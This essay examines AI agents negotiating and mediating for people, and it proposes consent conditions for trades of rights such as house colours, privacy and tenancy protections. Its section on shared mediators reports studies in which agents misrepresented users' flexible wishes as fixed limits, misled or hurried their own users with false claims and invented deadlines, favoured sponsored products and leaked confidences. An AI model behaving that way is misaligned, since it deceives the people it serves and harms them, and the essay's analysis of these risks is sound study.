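If Alice and Bob each have an agent, one agent may bargain better than the other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents, using models that are old by now, haggle over the prices of real products such as cars, electronics and houses. Compared with deals between two strong agents, buyers with a weak agent paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with a weak agent received 7% to 14% less.

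*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measures profits in a simulated supply chain, where the gap is wider. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the seller earned $931 and the buyer $562. When they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini earned $680 as the seller and GPT-5.2 earned $824 as the buyer. The smaller model earned $251 less than the larger one did as a seller, and $262 less as a buyer. Their combined profit was nearly the same either way, $1,493 and $1,504, so the larger model mostly took a bigger share of the profit rather than increasing it.

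Unlike those simulations, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real people with something to lose. 69 of the company's employees told an AI interviewer what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then bargained for them without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

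On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences were large relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 on average and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku did, a split that chance could easily produce.

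People only had to carry out the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, so nobody really lost money to a stronger agent, and people might look harder at a price they had to pay. But Anthropic also showed them the results of all four markets side by side, which customers would normally never see. A bad deal over a right would be even harder to notice than a bad deal on a bike, because a bike has a usual price and Alice can't look up what other people got for giving up blue.

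If both neighbours use a single mediator, neither has a better agent than the other, but both depend on one system to treat them fairly. Somebody could abuse that dependence in at least four ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

### Overstating a wish

If the drums merely annoy Bob but he tells the assistant that they are ruining his health, the assistant may ask Alice for a bigger concession than she would otherwise have to make. When people's valuations are private, no mediator can completely remove the temptation to exaggerate.

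Some people misreport their preferences to central procedures, and they often end up worse off as a result. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026), parents and students ranked schools, and a procedure then assigned the places. Under the procedure that people manipulated most, misreporting left 41% worse off and only 6% better off. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), some AI agents also gave false preferences to a matching procedure, which benefited them and left other agents worse off.

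An agent may also exaggerate without its user's permission. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, some of which could consult a simulated user. Agents that could consult a user presented a flexible wish as a fixed limit in 17.4% of negotiations, compared with 2.9% for agents with only written instructions. One user told the agent that a figure was a target, not a minimum, and that it should not invent a stricter limit. The agent then told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Exaggerating in this way was almost unrelated to how well the user did.

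Researchers have observed exaggeration in school choice and in bargaining between agents. So far, people have only argued that someone would falsely tell a mediator they mind a neighbour's private life in order to be paid for tolerating it. Hale and Gratch couldn't have detected this pretence, because they scored sellers by the priorities the sellers had stated.

### Using what people said in confidence

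Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, tested AI systems that serve several people at work and found that they leaked private information even when told to put privacy first. To schedule a meeting, for example, a system may need to know that someone is busy from 10 to 11, but not that they have a medical appointment. Averaged over eight models, a single agent serving everybody mentioned 36.8% of the facts it should have left out, compared with 19.0% when each person had their own agent and the agents talked to each other directly. The single agent leaked the most, though it did best at sharing a calendar.

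The kind of secret also matters. One of the models almost never brought up personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it included 35.7% of the private details attached to something useful. This is a problem for a mediator, because most of what people confide about a dispute is relevant to it. If Bob wants quiet after ten because he is ill, the assistant needs to mention the quiet hours and may well mention the illness too. The people in Gupta and colleagues' scenarios all had the same goals, so the leaks were accidents. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that affect people other than their user, describes a similar problem at home, where a shared voice assistant could reveal one person's sensitive remark to someone who speaks to it later.

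It is less clear how much a leak harms the person who confided. In the price negotiations, Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. But in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents given the other side's preferences didn't reliably get a better deal. They understood the information but didn't use it well, and better models may not have this weakness.

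Researchers have observed leaks in these experiments, but no mediator deliberately used one person's confidential information to help the other. A mediator could do that without leaking anything, for instance by proposing the highest price Bob has privately said he would pay.

### Favouring whoever pays

Suppose a landlord pays for the assistant that everyone in a building uses, and a tenant asks it to help settle a noise dispute with the landlord. The assistant might lean towards the landlord, even if nobody told it to cheat the tenant.

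The nearest evidence comes from shopping. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test of 23 leading models in which the company running the service gently steered them towards sponsored products. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Users could counter this with prompts of their own, and the best of four tested in the paper cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models.

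Companies that sell advertising in AI assistants generally label the advertisements and keep them visually separate from the assistant's answer, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). This would be hard to do in a mediation, because a proposal that favours the landlord would be the answer itself. The tenant also couldn't easily compare it with the proposals the assistant didn't make.

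Researchers have seen models favour a paying company over a user, but they have not yet seen a model favour the paying party in a mediation.

### Pressing for a settlement

A mediator rewarded for agreements has a reason to keep asking after someone says no. Such rewards are common. Hale and Gratch paid their human mediators a bonus of $1.50 to $3 only if the two sides agreed. Their group had the highest walk-away rate of the three, so the bonus didn't obviously help.

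Researchers also judge AI mediators by their settlements. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, built a test from 972 real disputes, of which 19% were between neighbours or within a community and 18% concerned family and marriage. They score a mediator on how many cases it settles, how quickly it settles them, and how far the parties' attitudes change. They also trained their own mediator by reinforcement learning, with an AI model's feedback as the reward. One of the approved strategies is to be tactfully vague, for example by telling a young couple's relative that there is no need to dwell on who is right. That may well calm a family quarrel, but a person whose rights are at stake may have good reason to dwell on who is right. *ProMediate* (2025), another test of AI mediators, includes a settlement-focused style with instructions to "push for compromise".

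These papers show that the incentive exists, but they don't show that it has made an AI mediator press anyone into giving up a right. In the negotiations that Pan and colleagues ran, however, agents misled or hurried their own simulated user in 14.3% of cases, most often by misreporting what the other side had offered or leaving out an important alternative. One agent urged its user to accept, saying the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although there was no time limit. The rate ranged from 1.6% for one model to 50% for another, and this behavior did not get users better deals.

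In those games, both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, so an agent that hurried its user at least made that less likely. But if Alice turns down red and yellow, she still has her right to a blue house. A mediator that had learned from games or scores in which every refusal counts as zero could treat her refusal as a failure and ask again.

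## When an assistant should propose a trade, and what valid consent requires

Even an assistant that accepts a refusal has to decide whether to propose a trade. Suppose Alice and Bob's shared assistant is fairly sure that both would prefer red and yellow to blue and green, and neither has mentioned a trade. It could say nothing, tell them that a trade is possible, draft terms for one, or decline to help with one.

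### Four ways to respond

If the assistant says nothing, both neighbours keep the colours they chose, and neither has to defend that choice. Silence also protects them from the assistant's mistakes, since grumbling about green paint is poor evidence that someone would live in a red house to get rid of it. But if the assistant has understood them correctly, both miss an outcome they would have preferred. They may also wrongly conclude that no deal is possible, because people whose assistant points out a cheaper electricity tariff will expect it to mention other improvements too.

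If the assistant tells Alice and Bob that a trade exists, they learn the fact they were missing and can still set the terms themselves. But this also reveals their preferences to each other. If Alice hears that Bob would give up green for a red house next door, she learns how much he minds her blue one. A suggestion also carries more weight from a trusted assistant than from a stranger. Alice may take "you would both be happier" as a finding when it is a guess, and start to think of the color of her front wall as something to bargain with. *Choose Your Agent* showed that people don't always defer to such advice, but its players didn't have to live next door to each other afterwards.

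Drafting terms prevents quarrels later, because a draft can settle whether "yellow" means primrose or mustard, who paints first, and what happens if it rains. However, people tend to negotiate from whatever text is in front of them. In the drumming case, where any price between £30 and £50 suits both sides, a first draft that sets the price at £48 instead of £32 could move £16 a week from Bob to Alice. A finished contract also makes it easy to skip first asking whether Alice wants to bargain over her drums at all.

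By declining, the assistant avoids helping with deals that depend on threats or waive protections people can't legally sell. But people who want a deal badly enough will write one themselves, probably without an end date. They may also take the refusal as a judgement on them.

An assistant might stay silent until Alice asks, then tell her what it is allowed to share, and draft terms once both neighbours want them. The hard part is deciding what has to happen before each step.

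### What mediators' rules add

American mediators have a common code, the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution first issued in 1994 and revised in 2005. The copy for a spring 2026 summit has the same wording on the points below.

The *Model Standards* start with self-determination, which means that the parties make their own free and informed decisions. A mediator must not undermine this for a higher settlement rate, a larger fee or their own ego, or because a court or programme administrator wants results. If the same rule applied to AI, a company could not reward its assistant simply for producing agreements, because the training would then instil a motive that the rule forbids. The *Model Standards* acknowledge that a mediator "cannot personally ensure that each party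 has made free and informed choices", but say that, where appropriate, the mediator should tell the parties how important it is to consult other professionals.

Mediators must also turn down cases they cannot handle impartially, even when nothing is wrong with the deal. If a landlord pays for the assistant, or if it helped Alice write angry letters to Bob, it may have to tell both sides to find another mediator.

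People also need to know whom the mediator works for. The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* explains an American Bar Association opinion about lawyers who mediate. A lawyer who represents one side may exaggerate a little, as everybody expects, but a mediator may not, because the parties rely more on someone they think is neutral. Lawyers who mediate must also make sure people understand that they represent neither side. Alice could easily think her assistant represents her when it suggests that she live in a red house, because it also drafts her emails. Before it raises any trade, it should tell her that on this matter it is also working for Bob.

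Mediators disagree about how much they should suggest. In the 1990s the law professor Leonard Riskin sorted mediators' approaches into a grid. One side runs from facilitative mediators, who help people talk and find their own solution, to evaluative ones, who give their own view of what is fair or what a court would probably do. Riskin's *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* presented the grid partly as a way to help people choose a mediator. *Mapping Mediation* (1998) replied that a neutral person's evaluation can be useful but should not be called mediation. By that standard, an assistant that said £40 was a fair price for quiet would not be mediating, even if the figure was helpful.

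The two labels may be too crude. ADR Times' *The Riskin Grid* reports that in 2003 Riskin tried to replace them with "elicitive" and "directive", and that skilled mediators change their approach within a single mediation. The Wolters Kluwer law blog post *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework* calls both models very misleading. According to *The Who of Mediation* (2013), Riskin later came to ask whether a mediator makes a particular move on their own initiative or because the parties invited it. That distinction is the most useful one for an assistant. If Alice asks what people usually pay for quiet, the assistant can tell her. Giving her the same figure uninvited while she was practising would be much more intrusive.

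The people in a dispute can therefore consent first to the conversation and then to its result. Nolan-Haley (1999), in *Informed Consent in Mediation*, argues that how much a mediator must do to secure informed consent depends on the setting, how voluntary the consent is, and whether people have lawyers. Neighbours who settle a dispute on their phones have no lawyer and may not notice that they are in a mediation. By Nolan-Haley's reasoning, an assistant owes them more explanation than a mediator owes two companies with legal teams.

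None of these rules binds an AI assistant. Exon warns in *Mediation Standards of Conduct* that such codes may be "a simple roadmap without any teeth" even for human mediators. The companies that build assistants have written their own rules.

### An assistant with two principals

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, lists Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users as principals. If Claude bargains for Alice alone, Bob is not a principal, so Claude should be honest and considerate towards him without representing his interests. This rule is clear when each neighbour has their own agent.

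The right approach is less clear when the neighbours share an assistant. Anthropic's guidance on conflicts between operators and users generally favours the operator, unless that would mean working against the user's basic interests. Alice and Bob are both users and neither has authority over the other, so this guidance doesn't settle whose wishes come first. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". Each neighbour's paint is their own to choose, so Claude can respect both of them by leaving both choices alone. To suggest red and yellow, it would have to ask each of them to let the other's wishes affect their own choice of paint.

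In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to fix a bug, and Claude should point out any others it notices, though it need not fix them. By analogy, it seems that Claude should mention a possible trade and leave the neighbours to make it. But mentioning the trade to Alice reveals something about Bob, whereas a list of bugs reveals only the state of the user's own code.

OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the version of 29 October 2026 arranges its guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains two that matter here. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model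 Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that a model should check with the user when it sees a new opportunity the user might want, which supports asking Alice about a trade. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model may help people reflect, but its forecast of what they will choose does not count as their choice. An assistant may therefore predict that Alice would accept red, but it still has to ask her.

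The new Model Spec also covers secrets. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a user who has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy and later asks it to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant. ChatGPT should leave out the pregnancy, which is easy because the message makes sense without it. A mediator has a harder task. A proposal that Alice paint red in return for yellow makes sense only if Bob minds her blue house, so the assistant can't send it without revealing his secret.

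OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that their models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI, for example, says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). It would therefore be safer to build important rules into the software, for instance by blocking any message about a trade until both people have agreed to receive such messages.

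### Asking both people in private

Dating apps have a well-known way of asking an awkward question. Two people learn that they like each other only if both have said so. An assistant could treat trades the same way:

1. When Alice and Bob first set up the assistant, each chooses whether to receive questions about possible trades.
2. If both have agreed, the assistant asks Alice alone whether she would paint red this time if Bob painted yellow. It asks Bob the matching question.
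3. If both say yes, it tells them both. Otherwise it tells neither of them anything and doesn't ask again this time.

As long as the terms are fixed, neither person has a reason to lie about what they would accept. Saying yes to terms they would accept can help them but can't hurt them, as with an agreement that takes effect only if both sign. Fixed terms miss some deals. In the drumming case, a fixed price of £25 would miss one because Alice wants at least £30.

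The table shows what each neighbour can work out afterwards.

| Alice's answer | Bob's answer | What Alice learns | What Bob learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Bob accepted | Alice accepted |
| Yes | No | Bob refused | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Nothing | Alice refused |
| No | No | Nothing | Nothing |

If Alice says yes and Bob says no, he never finds out that she was willing, so her willingness can't weaken her position later. She is also spared an open rejection. But when she hears nothing, she can infer that Bob said no, because she knows she said yes. Cryptography can't prevent this. Even if the neighbours' phones checked for two yeses without revealing either answer to anyone, Alice would still know that she said yes and that no deal followed.

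So the method protects people who want a trade better than people who want to keep their right. That priority should be reversed in a case like Leila's headscarf, where she most needs to be able to refuse without Sam knowing.

The assistant can give people who refuse some cover by making silence ambiguous. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is as likely to accept as to refuse. If the assistant always reports two yeses, silence tells her for certain that he refused. If it has announced that it will discard half of all such matches at random, the probability that he refused is only

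0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

Discarding half of the matches loses half of the good deals. Discarding one in five loses fewer, but then there is a 5/6 probability that silence means the other person refused. The assistant could instead hold each match for a random number of weeks before reporting it, which would delay deals rather than lose them. Alice could then infer little from a short silence, but a long enough silence would still reveal the refusal.

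In larger groups, a refusal is harder to trace to one person, even without such tricks. Suppose a plan for the street needs a yes from Alice, Bob and two others, and each of the other three independently has a 1/2 chance of refusing. If Alice says yes and hears nothing, at least one of the three has refused, but the probability that Bob refused rises only from 1/2 to 4/7.

Asking a question can also reveal information. If the assistant asks Alice about red paint only after Bob has complained about blue, she can guess why it is asking. To avoid this, it could send everyone in the street the same questions about paint, noise and parking every spring, whether or not anybody has complained. Many of the questions would be unnecessary, and they might lead people to start minding things that had never bothered them, such as the colour of a neighbour's house.

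Repeated questions would let people extract information from each other. Bob could offer £5 for quiet, then £10, then £15, and stop as soon as Alice accepted. If she answered honestly, he would find her minimum of £30 and keep the entire gain. A limit of one question per subject per year would make this impractical and spare her the nagging.

### Six conditions for consent

If both people say yes to a deal, they like the sound of it, but six further conditions should hold for their consent to be valid. Some come from existing rules, and others are inferences from the cases of Alice, Bob, Leila and Sam.

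| Condition | What goes wrong without it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Each person knows what will happen without a deal | They pay to avoid something that would never have happened | *Model Standards* and Nolan-Haley on informed choice |
| Each confirms in private | They agree because the other person is listening | Inference |
| Refusing brings no penalty | The proposal is really a threat | *Model Standards* on free choice |
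| The deal covers one matter and has an end date | A favour becomes a permanent promise | Inference |
| Each can withdraw | People stay bound after they change their minds | Existing law for some waivers, and inference for the rest |
| No agent waives a right without its principal's own decision | A guess about someone's wishes binds them | OpenAI's rule on predictions, which Mowshowitz quotes, and inference for rights |

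The condition that each side know what will happen without a deal can conflict with confidentiality. Suppose Bob has privately told the assistant that he is tired of green and will probably paint his house yellow anyway. Without knowing this, Alice would give up blue in return for something she would probably get anyway. The assistant can't tell her without breaking Bob's confidence, and if it proposes the trade without telling her, her consent rests on a mistake. It should not propose the trade unless Bob lets it share what he said. An assistant that hears confidences from both sides will therefore sometimes know of a deal that both would accept but that it should not propose.

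Private confirmation should come after the terms are final, because someone may like an idea but dislike the details. A day's delay would help too. Private confirmation will not work if one person reads the other's phone, so in such a household the assistant should assume the answer isn't private.

An assistant can promise not to penalise anyone for refusing. It can stop asking, keep the refusal secret and go on helping as before. Anthropic already forbids Claude from creating false urgency or exploiting people's emotions against their interests. But an assistant cannot stop Bob from sulking or an employer from remembering who refused. It should therefore not propose a trade on its own initiative if a person who refuses is likely to end up worse off than if nobody had asked.

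The end date and the right to withdraw are easiest to arrange when people can undo what they did, as Alice can by repainting next spring. If one neighbour's withdrawal releases both on the same day, neither can use it to cheat. When an act cannot be undone, withdrawal can only stop what has not yet happened, so the assistant should suggest a smaller first step.

The last condition matters more as assistants do more on their own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that are always on and work across a user's apps. Users define what these agents may do independently, a separate check runs before they act, and OpenAI promises to leave important decisions to users. Someone still has to decide which decisions are important. If Alice tells her agent to "sort things out with next door", it may reasonably book a painter, but it shouldn't agree to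 give up her choice of colour, because her instruction was about chores and she may never have considered that her agent could trade away a right.

These conditions don't guarantee a fair deal. Even if Bob knows exactly what will happen without Carl's generator, confirms the purchase in private and can return the generator next week, he will still pay £1,500 during the storm because his insulin is getting warm. The conditions also don't protect people like Carol, whose consent nobody asked for. For small matters, such as two flatmates agreeing to run the washing machine before nine, a day's delay and a private interview would be excessive.

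### Five cases

How much care an assistant should take depends on whose business the matter is, how easily people can refuse, and whether they can undo the deal. The table shows how it should respond in each case, both when nobody has raised a trade and when somebody asks for help with one.

| Case | Nobody has raised it | Somebody asks for help |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours between flatmates | Suggest one openly | Draft terms |
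| House colours | Ask both in private, if they accept such questions | Draft terms once both have said yes |
| A couple's access to each other's messages | Say nothing | Decline to arrange full access, and offer something narrower |
| An employee's privacy for a bonus | Say nothing | Decline to mediate, but explain the offer to the employee |
| A tenant's legal protection for lower rent | Say nothing | Decline to draft it, and look for other ways to cut the rent |

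**Quiet hours between flatmates.** Maya works nights and sleeps until noon, and Tom practises the trumpet at ten. When she gets home at two in the morning, she fries onions and wakes him. Each is affected by the other's noise, so neither is prying into the other's life. The assistant can ask them together whether they would like to agree on quiet hours, without mentioning who complained about what. It can then propose no trumpet before noon and no frying after midnight, for one month. If Tom hates the arrangement, he can say so on any morning and they go back to the old one. If Maya owns the flat and Tom rents his room from her, it is worth confirming his consent privately, because he may agree to anything to keep the room.

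**The house colours.** Here the assistant would be raising one neighbour's wish about the other's house. It shouldn't turn Bob's complaint into a proposal, but it can ask both neighbours privately if they have agreed to receive such questions. Each would learn of the other's refusal, but this matters little because neither needs the other for money, housing or company. The agreement should cover only this round of painting, and both painters should come on the same day. If Alice and Bob wanted red and yellow out of spite, the assistant could still write the agreement at their request, but it shouldn't suggest one.

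Nina and Omar would each like to read the other's messages, and each might accept being read in return. Their preferences could be ranked the same way as in the painted-houses trade, but refusing would do the refuser far more harm. Suppose 100 people have a partner who proposes this deal, and 10 of them have something to hide. If 9 of those 10 refuse, and 27 of the other 90 refuse because they value their privacy, then 27 of the 36 refusers are hiding nothing. Yet a partner who reasons correctly will now think a refuser has a 1/4 chance of hiding something, up from 1/10. Asking Nina and Omar privately doesn't help, because if one says yes and there is no deal, that person can infer that the other refused. Withdrawing later would look just as suspicious.

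The messages also contain what friends and relatives wrote to only one of the two. If Nina's sister wrote to her about getting divorced, the sister has not agreed to let Omar read it, and the couple can't agree for her. The assistant should therefore never suggest full access to each other's messages, or pass on a request for it from one partner to the other. If Nina and Omar ask together, it can decline to set up full access and offer to help with what they need, such as a shared calendar or a joint folder for the children's school messages. They can still show each other their phones if they want to. If one of them is frightened of the other, even a joint request is little evidence that both agree, and the assistant should offer each of them help separately.

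**Privacy for a bonus.** A firm offers each employee £600 a year to let an app track their location and sleep. Whether this is a bonus depends on what the firm would have paid them otherwise. If it had planned to raise everybody's salary from £30,000 to £30,600 and replaced the rise with this offer, an employee who refuses loses £600 a year. Refusing may also hurt their chances of promotion, because the same managers decide on promotions. For this reason, European data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to most monitoring by their employer.

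An assistant provided by the firm should not present itself as a neutral go-between. It can explain to an employee what data the app collects, who sees that data, what happens to people who refuse, and where to find independent advice. It should not recommend the deal to thousands of colleagues one by one, since their acceptances may together make refusal harder for the rest. A union or works council could negotiate for them all. The firm could reasonably stop paying the bonus to an employee who later withdraws, because that only ends the exchange. Demanding back money paid for months when the app was running would penalize the employee for withdrawing.

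Sofia's landlord offers to cut her rent by £50 a month, or £600 a year, if she gives up her legal right to have the heating repaired. If the boiler has a 20% chance of needing a £2,500 replacement in any year, giving up that right would cost her an average of £500 a year, so the deal appears to leave her £100 a year better off. But someone who needs an extra £50 a month is unlikely to have £2,500 when the boiler fails, and could be left without heating in January.

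In England, a landlord who lets a home for less than seven years must keep the heating in repair, and a term that shifts this duty to the tenant has no effect unless a county court has approved it. Sofia may still believe such a term, especially if an assistant drafted it, and pay for a boiler that the landlord owes her. The assistant should decline to draft it, explain why, and direct her to a housing adviser. It can then look for something else the landlord values, such as a longer stay or someone to look after the garden. Sofia can still waive small rights as the need arises, for example by letting a plumber in at an hour's notice when she could insist on more.

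### Is this paternalistic?

Sofia might answer that she has done the sums, wants the £50, and didn't ask for a lecture. All this caution could look like a refusal to trust adults with their own affairs, which worries both companies. Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and the passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

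That warning also applies to an assistant that proposes too much. Deciding from Alice's complaints that she would be happier in a red house is as presumptuous as deciding that she should not be allowed to trade. Most of the conditions prevent both mistakes because they leave the decision with her. For example, the assistant must tell her what happens if she refuses, ask her in private and wait for her own answer.

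Three of the recommendations do restrict people. One requires an end date and a way out. Suppose Bob wants to plant an expensive garden that only looks right beside a red house. He might pay Alice well to promise to keep her house red for twenty years, but pay nothing if she could withdraw the promise in spring. For a matter like paint, the assistant should include an end date by default and let both people change it after each confirms in private that they want to. For Leila's headscarf, the end date should be harder to change, because a person's reasons for dressing as she does may change in ways nobody can price in advance.

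An assistant that stays silent about some trades also restricts people who would have welcomed the suggestion. They could still think of a trade themselves, but the assistant may be the only one that knows both sides. The opt-in question reduces this problem, since people who want to hear about possible trades can say so once. Messages between couples are an exception, because even being asked can do damage.

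The last restriction is declining to help. A friend who won't draft Sofia's agreement leaves her free to ask another friend. An assistant's refusal leaves people that freedom only while they can get help elsewhere, which is why Anthropic requires Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even when it can't explain the reason. If almost everyone in a country used the same assistant, its refusal would be close to a ban, and a company would be making a decision that belongs to a legislature. In that situation the assistant should decline only where the law already refuses to enforce the deal, where someone is making a threat, or where the deal gives away something that belongs to people outside it. Sofia's repairs and the couple's messages both meet that test. The employee's bonus may not, so the assistant would do better to explain the offer, say clearly who pays for the assistant, and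 let the employee decide.
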